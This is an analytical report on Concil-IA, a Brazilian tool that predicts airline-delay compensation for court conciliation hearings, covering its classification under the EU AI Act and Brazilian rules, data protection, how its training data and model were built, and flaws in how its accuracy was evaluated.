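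### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) doesn't govern a hearing in Brazil, but it applies to some developers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems or the results, as Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* notes. A European court that adopted a tool like Concil-IA would therefore have to consider the Act even if the developer was Brazilian.

Point 8(a) of the Act's Annex III lists two kinds of high-risk tool. The first helps a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The second does similar work in alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which resolves disputes outside the courts, for example by arbitration or mediation. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, limits the second kind to ADR procedures whose outcome has legal effects for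 the parties.

The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in the accompanying chapter on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). The wording may also change after the consultation, which ran until 23 July 2026. In it, sixteen arbitral institutions objected that the draft could impose duties on the wrong organisations.

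#### Conciliators inside a court

The guidelines are clear about most users. A judge is a judicial authority, but an office that only manages the courts is not. Parties and their lawyers act for themselves, so tools made for them fall outside point 8(a).

Neither the part on judicial authorities nor the part on ADR clearly covers a court's own conciliator. The Commission describes a judicial authority as a body with the power to make binding decisions, which a conciliator lacks. The conciliator might still act on the court's behalf, since that phrase includes people to whom a judge delegates part of the court's work. The ADR part names conciliation as an example but defines ADR as taking place out of court.

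The Commission explains the ADR rule as a way of giving people the same protection inside and outside the ordinary courts. This suggests that the tool is covered, although a developer might conclude that it falls into a gap. It would be odd if a tool were high-risk when a judge or an arbitration centre used it, but not when a court used it to try to settle the same kind of case.

#### Applying the law to the facts

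An outcome estimate almost certainly meets this part of the test. The Commission interprets it broadly and includes tools that help with only one element of a judgment, even if they don't recommend a decision. A tool that reads the facts of a case and suggests how precedents apply to it is high-risk, while a search engine that finds judgments by keyword is not.

Two of the Commission's examples resemble Concil-IA. One drafts small-claims decisions from structured case data. The other finds similar past cases and uses their outcomes to suggest text for the new decision. Concil-IA does not draft text, but it uses the length of the delay and the airline's conduct to estimate the amount a judge would award, which is an important part of the decision.

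#### The exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts an otherwise high-risk tool if it performs one of four limited tasks. The developer decides whether an exemption applies, but the Commission wants developers to interpret the exemptions narrowly.

| Exempt task | Example | Does an outcome estimate qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting documents into fixed folders | No, because it evaluates the claim |
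| Improving finished human work | Correcting the style of a judgment | No, because nobody has yet valued the claim |
| Detecting patterns in decisions | Comparing finished decisions with earlier ones | No, because it proposes a value for a live case |
| Preparing for an assessment | Listing the relevant legal provisions | No, because it gives a result for this case |

A high-risk tool is still high-risk even if a conciliator can ignore its figure, because the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for such tools. No exemption is available if the tool profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or behaviour.

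A court could avoid the case-specific evaluation by showing everyone the same information, such as the range of past awards for delays of more than four hours. The Commission accepts general background information as preparatory, so such a tool would have a better chance of an exemption. In Brazil, it would also be less likely to fall under AR4. But the passenger would have to work out where her own case belongs in the range, and the airline's lawyer would probably do that better.

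#### Whether a settlement has legal effects

If the tool counts as ADR, its classification depends on how the procedure ends. The Commission considers that a tool is outside point 8(a) if the procedure ends in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. Arbitration is different because an arbitrator's award generally binds the parties in the same way as a judgment.

Mediation and conciliation usually end in a voluntary agreement, but the EU's Mediation Directive allows the parties to have a court or another authority make it enforceable. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore asks developers to check national law case by case. The outcome need only bind one side, as in some consumer schemes where only the trader has to accept the result.

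A settlement that a judge has approved seems to fall on the high-risk side of this line, because a European court with a procedure like Brazil's *homologação* would give it the effect of a judgment. A developer could reply that the settlement is binding because the parties consented to it, and that the conciliator imposes nothing. This is a serious argument, since the Commission itself stresses that conciliation is voluntary. But a developer must classify the tool before anyone uses it, without knowing how each hearing will end. If the court routinely approves settlements, it is safer to treat the tool as high-risk.

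The guidelines mention mediation and conciliation but give no example of a tool that shows parties a predicted award. Developers have to reason from the examples for judges, which are little help with the separate problem of a tool influencing a party's own choice.

#### Duties and dates

Developers of high-risk tools must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and build in record-keeping. Under Article 14, they must also design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the tool. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite having information that should count against it. Even if the design allows all this, conciliators may not be able to do it during a short hearing.

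These duties will apply to Annex III tools from 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* stresses that the substance of the duties hasn't changed. Some transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, including the rule that people must know when they are dealing with a chatbot. A version of the estimator that interviewed the passenger in conversation would therefore already be subject to a disclosure duty, whatever its risk category.

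A court might avoid the later duties if it puts its tool into service before December 2027. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, but Mondaq considers it unclear how the delay affects public authorities. A court also has reason to update its model as judges' awards change, and a large enough update could make the duties apply.

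#### The revised consumer ADR directive

The EU revised its directive on consumer ADR in 2025, through Directive 2025/2647. According to the Commission's summary, an ADR body that uses automated means in its decision-making must tell the parties, who may then ask for a human to review the outcome. The rule covers decisions about whether to accept a dispute and how to resolve it, but not purely administrative tasks. It also applies to simple software that doesn't count as AI, so a developer couldn't avoid it by replacing a machine-learning model with a fixed formula.

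The directive concerns out-of-court bodies, so it would normally not cover a small claims court's own conciliation. Its safeguard would also be awkward to apply to an outcome estimate. If a body's software proposed R$4,000 as the solution, the passenger could ask a person to review it. But if the software only showed R$4,000 as an estimate and she then accepted an offer of that amount, the outcome would be her own agreement, and it is less clear what a person would review. A court could still adopt a similar safeguard by letting either party ask a qualified person to check the estimate before the parties sign.

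### Negotiation aids as a source of risk

Aura Esther Vilalta and Marian Gili Saldaña, two legal scholars in Catalonia, have proposed a more detailed classification for AI in dispute resolution. Their university describes it in Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Study helps define how to use AI for dispute resolution*. It has four levels:

| Risk | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Minimum | Administrative work that doesn't affect the outcome, such as translation or transcription |
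| Limited | Interacts with parties, provides information or sorts complaints |
| High | Assists parties with results that may have legal effects, such as drafting documents or giving advice based on precedents |
| Unacceptable | Makes decisions with legal effects without human supervision |

They warn that seemingly harmless tools, such as negotiation aids, can influence the parties' decisions. On their scale, an estimate calculated from past judgments would probably be high-risk, because it resembles advice based on precedents. An estimate for one passenger's claim bears directly on whether she should settle, because she learns from it what to expect in her own case. This would weaken a developer's argument that the tool only provides information and belongs at the limited level.

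The classification is an academic proposal with no legal force. It is useful here mainly because it is based on the effect on the parties, whereas point 8(a) mainly covers help given to a judge or ADR body. The two approaches can give opposite results for the same figure. For example, an estimator that a passenger uses on her own is outside point 8(a), although she may rely on it more heavily than a judge would.

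### One screen under both sets of rules

Suppose a passenger without a lawyer is in a conciliation hearing where a screen shows an estimated award of R$6,000. The table applies Resolution 615 and the Commission's draft reading of the AI Act to this hearing and some variations on it.

| Who uses the estimate | Brazil | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger alone, on a university website | Probably outside the resolution | Outside point 8(a) |
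| The parties and a court conciliator, with no judicial approval of the agreement | High-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| The parties and a court conciliator, with judicial approval | High-risk | Probably high-risk |
| A judge deciding the case | High-risk | High-risk |
| An out-of-court body whose decision binds the trader | Outside the resolution | High-risk |

In the EU, judicial approval of the agreement can change how the same screen is classified, even though the figure influences the passenger before the judge sees the agreement. The Brazilian annex is better suited to this problem because it explicitly covers quantifying damage, regardless of how the procedure ends.

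Even in Brazil, a court could comply with the rules without giving the passenger the information she most needs. The court must publish the tool's performance and risk of error and inform users about its limits, but it may do so through general notices and guides. The average error of R$1,672 could therefore appear in a report on the court's website while the screen showed R$6,000 and a short notice that the figure was advisory. A court that wants her to understand the estimate will have to do more than the rules require and put the likely error beside the figure.

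### Data protection and confidentiality

An estimator is trained mainly on past judgments, which contain names and sometimes medical or family details. The CNJ requires courts to anonymise such data whenever possible, and always when they are confidential. Courts may collect only the data needed for training, and good practice is to delete any personal data not anonymised once training ends. They must also keep a copy of the dataset behind each important version of the model for auditors, normally for at least a year after replacing that version. A court can meet both demands most easily by anonymising the judgments before training and archiving the anonymised dataset.

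At the hearing, the passenger may reveal new health information, such as that she was pregnant or missed medical treatment. Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, gives this information extra protection. The law also lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. An estimate that the parties are free to reject may not count as such a decision, so the passenger may not be able to use that right to correct a wrong figure.

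Article 166 of Brazil's 2015 Code of Civil Procedure makes all information produced during conciliation confidential, and nobody may use it for a purpose the parties haven't expressly agreed to. Conciliators may not disclose or testify about what they learned during the procedure. If the passenger says during the talks that she would accept R$3,000, the judge who later hears her case shouldn't find that out from the estimator's records.

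This partly conflicts with the logs that Resolution 615 requires for high-risk tools. Auditors need to know which answers produced which estimate, but rarely need the parties' names and offers. The court could log the answers and the result under a code, keep the offers out of the tool, and store the log separately from the case file. It would also have to decide whether the judge may see the estimate if the talks fail. The estimate comes from a model, but the answers behind it may include things the passenger disclosed only in order to settle.

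Reusing hearing data to improve the model raises the same problem. The UFSC group might reasonably want to compare its estimates with the sums that parties accept, but the court would need a legal basis under the LGPD and, because of the confidentiality rule, the parties' express agreement. If an outside service retrains its model on the data it receives, the court must also remove or replace identifying details before sending anything. The cooperation agreement between the court and the university is the natural place to set out who may see the logs and how long they may keep them.

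## Building an estimate from past judgments

Concil-IA's model uses supervised learning, in which a program finds patterns linking the facts of past cases to their results and applies those patterns to a new case. Judges write in prose, so the team first had to turn each judgment into a row of a table, with a column for each relevant fact and another for the sum awarded. The team made many of the choices that affect the passenger's estimate at this stage.

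### Collecting the judgments

Sabo and colleagues report that they searched the UFSC court's judgments from February 2011 to May 2024 for the words *transporte aéreo* (air transport) or *voo* (flight) and found 1,861 judgments. Sabo had 1,163 judgments for the older model.

Because all the judgments come from one court, the estimates reflect the judges who would decide the passenger's case. But using one court also leaves the model with few examples of unusual claims, and its estimates may be wrong for other courts.

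The thirteen-year period provides more cases, but inflation makes the older awards hard to compare with recent ones. Brazilian consumer prices roughly doubled over those years, and the team doesn't mention adjusting the awards. The date of the judgment isn't one of the factors either, so an award of R$5,000 from 2011 counts the same as one from 2024. If judges have raised their awards along with prices, the older judgments will lower today's estimates.

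Claims that settled are missing from past judgments because no judge decided them. If airlines tend to settle the claims that would cost them most, the remaining judgments will understate what such claims are worth.

### Choosing and recording the facts

A legal specialist studied the judgments and listed what seemed to affect the awards:

| Subject | What the specialist recorded |
|---|---|
| Result | Whether the claim succeeded, whether the judge recognised moral damage, and the sum |
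| Journey | Delay and its length, cancellation, overbooking, failure to appear for boarding |
| Baggage | Permanent or temporary loss, length of the loss, damage or theft |
| Purchase | Withdrawal within seven days, failure to honour an offer |
| Responsibility | The passenger's own fault, bad weather, assistance from the airline |
| Vulnerability | Old age, pregnancy, disability, use of medication, or travel with children under 12 |

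The specialist then coded 1,174 judgments by hand, marking each factor as present, absent or undefined and entering any numbers. A short list of factors keeps the questionnaire manageable and the estimate fairly easy to explain, but it leaves out facts such as the passenger's missed medical appointment.

The facts the model learned from also come from judgments, which judges write after hearing the evidence and resolving disagreements about what happened. At the conciliation hearing, those disagreements are still open. The passenger may say that the airline gave her no meal, while the airline says it offered a voucher. If the conciliator enters the passenger's version, the estimate shows roughly what she would receive if the judge believed her.

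An earlier experiment has a similar limitation. In *Classification of Special Civil Court judgments using machine learning*, Sabo, Dal Pont and colleagues (2020) trained programs to sort the court's airline judgments into four results: claims upheld in full, upheld in part, dismissed, or closed without a ruling on the merits. Deleting the passage that announced the result barely reduced the programs' accuracy. But a judge who has decided to dismiss a claim writes the rest of the judgment to justify the dismissal, so the programs could have relied on that reasoning rather than on the facts alone. Predicting the result from what the parties know before the evidence hearing is harder.

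### Reading judgments with a language model

Coding judgments by hand is slow, so the team used one of OpenAI's GPT models to code the other 687. GPT models are large language models, which can read a text and answer questions about it. The prompt, or written instruction, defined 15 factors and asked for a short answer on each. Numbering the factors made the model less likely to skip some or give extra answers.

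To check the method, the team compared the language model's answers with the specialist's on two sets of 300 judgments. Sabo and colleagues list the results for successive versions of the prompt, including these:

| Version of the prompt | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 89.13% | 88.60% |
| Refined version | 92.51% and 92.27% (two runs) | 89.56% |
| Delay, its length and cancellation merged into one answer | 93.41% and 93.36% (two runs) | 89.92% |

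The changes raised accuracy by more than four percentage points on the first set but by only 1.3 points on the second. The team may have fitted the wording too closely to the first set, so the second is probably the better guide to accuracy on new judgments. Pereira, Marcos Junior and colleagues (2025) also put overall accuracy at about 90% in *Using GPT-4o as a factor extractor for Brazilian consumer law judgments*, the project's main account of the method.

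If that figure counts individual answers, a judgment with 15 answers has 1.5 errors on average, and the 687 judgments would have about 1,000 in total. Some of these errors would do little harm, but others could change what the model learns, for example if the table recorded a ten-hour delay as no delay.

#### Rare facts

Pereira and colleagues found that GPT-4o had trouble with unbalanced factors, where one answer is much more common than the other, and recommended targeted checks by experts. Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. In the hand-coded judgments, 86.59% involved no temporary loss of baggage, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 87% of the time while missing every case of temporary loss.

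Carvalho Neto (2026) found an extreme case of this when he tested how well language models sort appeals from Santa Catarina's state court into five areas of law. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, correctly identified no administrative law cases. It therefore scored zero for that area on F1, a measure that combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with how often its identifications are correct. A small Portuguese-language model that he trained for the task scored 0.91. Sorting appeals is different from finding facts in a judgment, and his labels came partly from a language model. Even so, a court should check accuracy separately for each factor, especially rare ones that can change an award substantially.

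#### Differences between the specialist's list and the prompt

The specialist's list and the prompt also define some factors differently. On the list, "no-show" means that the passenger failed to appear for boarding, which would normally help the airline. In the prompt that Sabo and colleagues published, it means that the airline cancelled the passenger's return flight because she had missed the outbound one, which is a common reason for suing. Similarly, the list includes bad weather that prevented the journey, while the prompt includes any unavoidable event that closed the airport. Unless the team reconciled these definitions, the same column could record one thing for the hand-coded judgments and another for the rest.

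The team didn't use the prompt to collect the result of the case or the sum awarded, although it needed the sum to train the estimator. It must have obtained the awards for the 687 judgments some other way, which it doesn't describe.

#### GPT-4o or GPT-4.5

Sabo and colleagues write that the project used GPT-4.5 to read the judgments, while Pereira and colleagues write that it used GPT-4o. "GPT-4.5" is almost certainly a mistake, because the journal accepted the paper by Sabo and colleagues on 3 February 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-4.5 until 27 February. A court repeating the work today would probably use a newer model and would have to measure that model's accuracy.

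### Preparing the table

#### Delays and baggage

The team grouped delays into numbered bands instead of using the exact number of hours. It based the bands on how often each length of delay occurred in the judgments.

| Band | Delay in reaching the destination | Share of hand-coded judgments |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Never arrived | 14.52% |
| 0 | None | 50.25% |
| 1 | Under 4 hours | 2.38% |
| 2 | 4 to under 8 hours | 10.70% |
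| 3 | 8 to under 12 hours | 10.78% |
| 4 | 12 to under 16 hours | 7.56% |
| 5 | 16 to under 24 hours | 6.03% |
| 6 | 24 to under 28 hours | 8.74% |
| 7 | 28 hours or more | 3.56% |

These shares add up to 114.52%. They add up to exactly 100% if the share for passengers who never arrived is left out, so the team probably counted those passengers twice, perhaps by also including them under "none".

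Bands make the model less sensitive to small differences and give it more examples of each kind of delay, but they also discard information. The passenger who arrived ten hours late is in band 3, so her estimate would be the same if she had arrived eight hours late. In the top band, a delay of 28 hours counts the same as one of three days.

Temporary baggage loss has five bands, from no loss to 169 hours or more. The longest band covers 2.55% of the hand-coded judgments, or about 30 cases, which is not much evidence for estimating compensation when a bag is missing for more than a week.

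#### Outliers

The team removed outliers, meaning rare values far from the rest, with a method based on quartiles, which divide a sorted list into four equal parts. Usually, the researcher measures the distance between the first and third quartiles and discards any value more than one and a half times that distance below the first or above the third. For example, if the middle half of awards ran from R$4,000 to R$8,000, the researcher would discard awards above R$14,000.

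This stops one freak award from distorting the estimates. But if the team applied the method to awards, it may also have removed the most serious cases. A passenger with an exceptionally strong claim would then get an estimate based only on milder cases.

#### Copying cases to balance the awards

Moderate awards are much more common than very high or very low ones. A model trained on such data can achieve a low average error by always estimating close to the usual sum. To prevent this, the team divided the awards into 14 ranges and copied cases in the ranges that had fewer until all 14 had the same number.

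The copies give unusual awards more weight in the model, but they add no new evidence and can shift the estimates. Suppose ten judgments have identical facts, and nine of them award R$5,000 while one awards R$12,000. The average is R$5,700. If the team copied the R$12,000 judgment until it appeared nine times, the average would rise to R$8,500. A passenger with those facts would then see an estimate far above what judges usually award.

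### Training and choosing the model

The team used 80% of the prepared data to train the model and kept 20% to test it, with each award range represented in both parts. Copying cases before this split can put the same judgment in both parts, which makes the test too easy. The team then compared three methods.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the delay exceeded eight hours and whether the airline failed to help. The answers lead to a group of similar past cases, and the estimate is the average award in that group. To build the tree, the program tries many possible questions and keeps those that best separate high awards from low ones. Anyone can follow the route to an estimate, but a small change in the training data can produce a quite different tree.

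A random forest averages the estimates of many trees, each trained on a random selection of the cases. The errors of individual trees partly cancel out, so a forest is usually more accurate and more stable than one tree. But nobody can realistically follow a case's path through hundreds of trees.

AdaBoost builds its models one after another, each time giving more weight to the cases that the earlier models got most wrong. It can find patterns that a single tree misses, but it can also fit odd or wrongly coded judgments too closely. The standard version uses small trees, while the team describes its own version as a combination of random forests.

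The team chose the decision tree as the best balance of accuracy, clarity and computing time. It published error figures only for the tree, so a court cannot tell how much accuracy the team gave up for clarity. The tree would be an easy choice if a forest reduced the average error by R$50, but if the reduction were R$500, the parties might be better off with the forest and a separate explanation of its estimates.

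The researchers also adjusted each method's settings, such as the maximum number of questions in a row. Too few questions put very different claims in the same group, while too many leave groups of one or two cases. The team changed one setting at a time instead of testing every combination, citing limited computing power, so it may have missed a better combination. Testing every combination for a single tree on a few thousand rows of data normally takes an ordinary computer only minutes, so a court could easily ask for this.

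The team made these choices to try to minimise the root mean squared error. This measure squares each error before averaging, so one error of R$4,000 counts as much as sixteen of R$1,000. That suits a negotiation, where one very large error can do more harm than several small ones.

### An award if liable is not the value of the claim

The team removed two factors, the passenger's own fault and bad weather, from the model and turned them into screening questions. Either one normally means no compensation, however long the delay. Leaving them in would have obscured the link between delay and compensation, because the data would have included high awards for some long delays and no award for others just as long.

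The figure shown after the screening therefore assumes the airline is liable. But a yes-or-no question leaves no way to record doubt. If the airline blames a storm and the passenger blames a shortage of crew, neither knows what the judge will decide. Concil-IA also has a "skip step" option that takes conciliators straight to the result. A conciliator who used it to bypass the screening could show a figure for a claim the passenger is likely to lose.

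A claim is worth the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. With the R$6,000 award and the 70% chance from the earlier example, that is:

0.7 × R$6,000 + 0.3 × R$0 = R$4,200 before costs

If she mistakes the R$6,000 for the value of her claim, her minimum rises from R$3,900 to R$5,700, which is more than the R$5,000 the airline would pay. The case would then go to the judge even though the estimate was accurate and both sides could have gained from settling.

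The older UFSC model predicted the verdict and the amount separately, giving the parties both parts of this calculation. Souza and Duarte (2026), in *Modelo preditivo para a Justiça do Trabalho*, also treat losing as an outcome to predict. Their model for a regional labour court distinguishes decisions for the worker, dismissals, and cases closed without a ruling on the merits. A similar model for airline claims could provide the missing probability, but its accuracy would have to be tested separately.

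#### Dismissed claims in the training data

The R$6,000 estimates the award for a successful claim only if the model learned solely from successful claims. Sabo and colleagues describe their collection as judgments that order compensation, but it almost certainly included dismissed claims, because their first model had a separate band for awards of R$0, the specialist recorded whether each claim succeeded, and the table includes delays of less than four hours, for which judges at this court generally refuse moral damages.

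It is less clear whether dismissed claims were still in the data when the team trained the current model. The team reports removing outliers and certain columns, but not dismissed claims. It also doesn't give the limits of the 14 award ranges, which would show whether one of them was zero. No step in the published procedure would clearly have removed dismissed claims, so at least some probably remained. Only the team can confirm this, and a court should ask before it shows anyone the figure.

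Suppose ten passengers had the same delay and received no assistance. Eight were awarded R$6,000, and two received nothing because of bad weather. Once the team removes the weather column, the model has the same data for all ten cases, and their average award is R$4,800. A new passenger whose flight had no weather problem would pass the screening and see an estimate of R$4,800, although all eight comparable passengers received R$6,000. If the conciliator then multiplied that estimate by the passenger's 70% chance of winning, the result would be R$3,360 instead of R$4,200, because the R$4,800 average already includes part of the risk of losing.

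The simplest solution would be to train the model only on claims that succeeded, estimate the chance of success separately, and label the two figures clearly.

### Explaining one estimate with SHAP

Concil-IA charts which facts of the case raised or lowered the estimate using SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. In Concil-IA, it divides the difference between this estimate and the average one among the facts of the case.

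SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average estimate across a set of reference cases. The contributions of the factors then add up exactly to the estimate:

estimate = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φᵢ is the contribution of factor i, and n is the number of factors. The formula for each contribution is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is any group of factors other than i, |S| is the number of factors in it, and v(S) is the model's average estimate when only the factors in S are known. The second bracket is the change in the estimate when factor i is added. The first bracket is a weight, and the sum covers every group S. The result is the average change from adding factor i, taken over every order in which the factors could be added.

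The order matters because the effect of one fact can depend on another. In an invented case, the base value is R$5,500. The estimate would be R$7,000 with only the long delay, R$6,100 with only the lack of assistance, and R$8,200 with both.

| Order | Added by the long delay | Added by the lack of assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Delay first | R$1,500 | R$1,200 |
| Assistance first | R$2,100 | R$600 |
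| Average | R$1,800 | R$900 |

Suppose that the passenger also lost no baggage, and that this lowers the estimate by R$400 in whatever order the model learns it. The chart would show:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base value | R$5,500 |
| Long delay | +R$1,800 |
| No assistance | +R$900 |
| No lost baggage | −R$400 |
| Estimate | R$7,800 |

The chart shows how the model calculated its estimate, not how the law sets compensation. The model subtracts R$400 for the suitcase that arrived safely because some of the reference cases involved lost baggage, which raised their average. A judge would make no such deduction. The law does not set the R$900 for the missing meal and hotel room either, and the same fact could add more or less in other cases.

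The base value also depends on the reference cases. If the team used its balanced data, the copied cases would count towards the average, and R$5,500 would not be the court's average award. A passenger could easily mistake R$5,500 for the normal sum for a claim like hers.

The team found that the length of the delay, the airline's assistance, cancellation and baggage loss had the most influence on the estimates when averaged across all the cases. Rare factors have little effect on this average, even if they matter a great deal when they occur. A passenger will therefore find the chart for her own case more useful than the overall ranking.

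### Scoring the harm by legal criteria

Jorge Alberto Araujo, a labour judge in Porto Alegre, proposes a method in *Soppia* (2025) that starts from legal criteria instead of past awards. A detailed prompt guides a language model through the 12 criteria for moral damages in Brazil's labour code, including the intensity of the suffering, the chance of recovery, the degree of fault and any effort to reduce the harm.

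The language model gives each criterion a score from 1 to 5, with reasons, and multiplies the score by a fixed weight. For example, the chance of recovery has a weight of 2.5 and publicity 0.5. The total places the harm in one of four categories, from mild to very severe, each with its own compensation range.

Unlike a decision tree's splits, the weights are open to argument. A lawyer can object that publicity deserves more than 0.5, and Araujo encourages such objections. He also suggests that courts could adapt the method to consumer law by adding criteria such as the consumer's vulnerability. But the weights come from his own experience as a judge, and the scores still depend on how a language model interprets the facts. He doesn't compare the resulting ranges with actual awards. A passenger could use such a score to argue for what she should receive, but she would have no evidence that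 her judge would award it.

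## Testing whether the estimate is good enough to show

A court can test an estimator by comparing its estimates with judges' awards in cases that were not used to build the model. The Concil-IA team has published two error figures from such a comparison and considers them acceptable for conciliation hearings. But it didn't compare them with the error of a simple guess, and the order in which it describes preparing the data suggests the real errors may be larger.

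### What the error figures mean

The two figures are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

Here yᵢ is the award in case i, ŷᵢ is the estimate, and n is the number of cases. If five estimates are wrong by R$500, R$1,000, R$1,000, R$1,500 and R$4,000, the MAE is R$1,600 and the RMSE is about R$2,025. If all five were wrong by R$1,600, both measures would be R$1,600.

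Concil-IA has an MAE of R$1,672 and an RMSE of R$2,286. The team recorded the MAE to give users a practical margin of error, but many awards fall outside that margin, roughly four in ten if the errors follow a bell curve or a similar common pattern.

The team doesn't give the average award in its data, but *Regression applied to legal judgments to predict compensation for immaterial damage* (Dal Pont, Sabo and colleagues, 2023) used 928 earlier judgments from the same court, with awards from R$304 to R$25,000, averaging R$6,344. Concil-IA's MAE is about a quarter of that average. For a passenger whose judge would award R$3,000, an error equal to the MAE would be more than half the award.

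The earlier bargaining example offers a more practical measure. With a 70% chance of winning and combined costs of R$1,100, any error above R$1,571 shifts the settlement range so far that it no longer overlaps the correct one. A court could therefore report the share of estimates with errors below R$1,571. Concil-IA's published errors suggest that this share is between 50% and 60%.

### Results from the group's earlier models

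The first version of Concil-IA sorted cases into seven bands: no award, five bands of about R$2,000 each, and everything above R$10,000. Sabo and colleagues tested it on five groups of judgments. It picked the right band 50.56% of the time on average, from 43.46% in the worst group to 61.44% in the best. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Always picking the most common band could do much better, but the team doesn't report how often that would be right.

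The best and worst groups differed by 18 percentage points. With about 235 judgments in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about eight points. Some groups were probably harder to predict, perhaps because their judgments came from different years or judges.

The later change to a single sum doesn't prove that the model improved, because an estimate that is wrong by R$1,672 will usually fall in the wrong R$2,000 band too.

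The group reported much smaller errors for its older model. Dal Pont and colleagues tested 80 combinations of techniques, and the best had an MAE of R$803 and an RMSE of R$1,586. But its input included the judge's reasoning, as with the group's 2020 programs for sorting judgments, and nobody has that reasoning at a conciliation hearing.

The results for word sequences suggest that this helped. The most accurate technique had a median RMSE of R$1,765 when it used sequences of up to four words, compared with R$2,687 without them. The model may have learned to recognise the phrases that judges use before a high or low award.

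The best combination also excluded unusual judgments, even from the test. Dal Pont and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes future cases won't be unusual. Concil-IA's team also describes removing outliers before separating out the test cases. A court can't turn away a passenger because her claim is unusual, so it should keep such cases in the test.

The researchers considered an MAE below R$1,000 almost irrelevant in legal compensation. They argued that a consumer who would receive R$5,000 at the end of the case would readily accept R$4,000 at the beginning. Concil-IA's error is well above that limit. They also treat an error as if it were a discount for early payment. A passenger who knows the judge would award R$5,000 can choose to take R$4,000 now, but if the screen wrongly shows R$4,000, she doesn't know she is giving anything up.

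### Comparing the tool with a simple guess

Whether an MAE of R$1,672 is good depends on how much the awards vary. The simplest test is to compare it with the error from predicting the same sum for every case. The best sum to use is the median, the middle award when all the awards are in order.

The court takes the median of the training awards, uses it as the estimate for every test case, and averages the errors. Suppose the training median is R$5,000 and the test awards are R$3,000, R$5,000, R$5,000, R$6,000 and R$10,000. The errors are R$2,000, R$0, R$0, R$1,000 and R$5,000, so the MAE is R$1,600. In this invented example, using the median without considering the facts of any case gives a smaller average error than Concil-IA's published one.

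If a program always predicts the mean award, its RMSE equals the standard deviation of the awards, a measure of how much they vary. In the 2023 data, the standard deviation was R$3,471. Concil-IA's RMSE is 34% lower, which suggests that the facts of a case help it predict the award. But the comparison is rough because it uses two different datasets. The team also changed the spread of its awards by removing outliers and copying cases, so a proper baseline has to come from the team's own data.

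A court should also compare the model with a harder benchmark, such as a table of the median award for each length of delay, which would fit on one sheet of paper. If the model is barely more accurate than the table, the court may prefer the table because it is easier to explain and check.

A court could also use a share of the sum claimed as a baseline. *What Is Stressful About Medical Liability?*, a study of moral damages after fatal medical negligence, found that courts awarded about 18% of the sum claimed on average. Differences in the claims accounted for about 59% of the variation in awards. Airline cases may be different, and Concil-IA doesn't ask how much the passenger has claimed. Adding the claim to the model, rather than using it only for comparison, would let passengers raise their estimates by asking for more.

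### The same judgment in training and testing

The team appears to have copied judgments to balance its award ranges before it split the data. If so, copies of the same judgment could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

Suppose a judgment appears five times and one copy is in the test part. Each of the other four has a 20% chance of being there too, so the chance that at least one is in the training part is:

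1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.84%

The chance is 80% with two copies in total and 96% with three. Such copies would be common in the test, because every range except the largest needed them.

If a test judgment is also in the training data, the model can repeat the award instead of estimating it from similar cases. Suppose half the test rows have duplicates in the training data and an average error of R$600, while the other half are new and have an average error of R$2,700. The overall MAE would be R$1,650, but a new passenger should expect an error of R$2,700.

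Nobody outside the team can tell how much the copied cases affected the published figures, but the earlier study gives some reason for suspicion. Its single decision trees had a median RMSE of R$2,371 when they used word sequences from text that included the judge's reasoning. Concil-IA's tree had a slightly lower RMSE, even though it used only a short list of facts. This may be because the team had about twice as many judgments, but the copied cases could also be the reason.

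Copies can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. A decision tree with many questions can isolate one judgment and its copies, so testing on copies favours models that memorise. The team should therefore repeat its comparison of the decision tree and the random forest on data without copies. The team also appears to have used the same test cases to choose the model and to report its error. This makes the chosen model look more accurate than it is, because the best of several results is partly due to luck.

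To avoid these problems, the court should ask the team to divide the original judgments into three parts before copying any. The team uses the first part to train the models, the second to choose between them, and the third only once, for the final test. If several passengers from the same flight sued separately, all their judgments should go in the same part. The team can then copy rare cases within the training part and leave the other two parts unchanged.

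The final test should use the most recent judgments, because the tool will have to estimate future awards. Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues did this for compensation at the European Court of Human Rights in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026). They trained models on judgments up to July 2019, chose settings using those up to December 2021, and tested the models on later ones.

### Estimates that lean towards rare awards

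Even if the team divides the data correctly, copying can pull the estimates towards rare awards, as with the R$12,000 judgment in the earlier example. If one range contains 30% of the judgments and another 2%, each judgment in the rare range counts 15 times as much as one in the common range.

The MAE measures only the size of the errors, so it can't show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. The court should also subtract each award from its estimate and average the results, keeping the plus and minus signs. A result of +R$700 would mean that the estimates of passengers' awards were R$700 too high on average, and −R$700 that they were R$700 too low.

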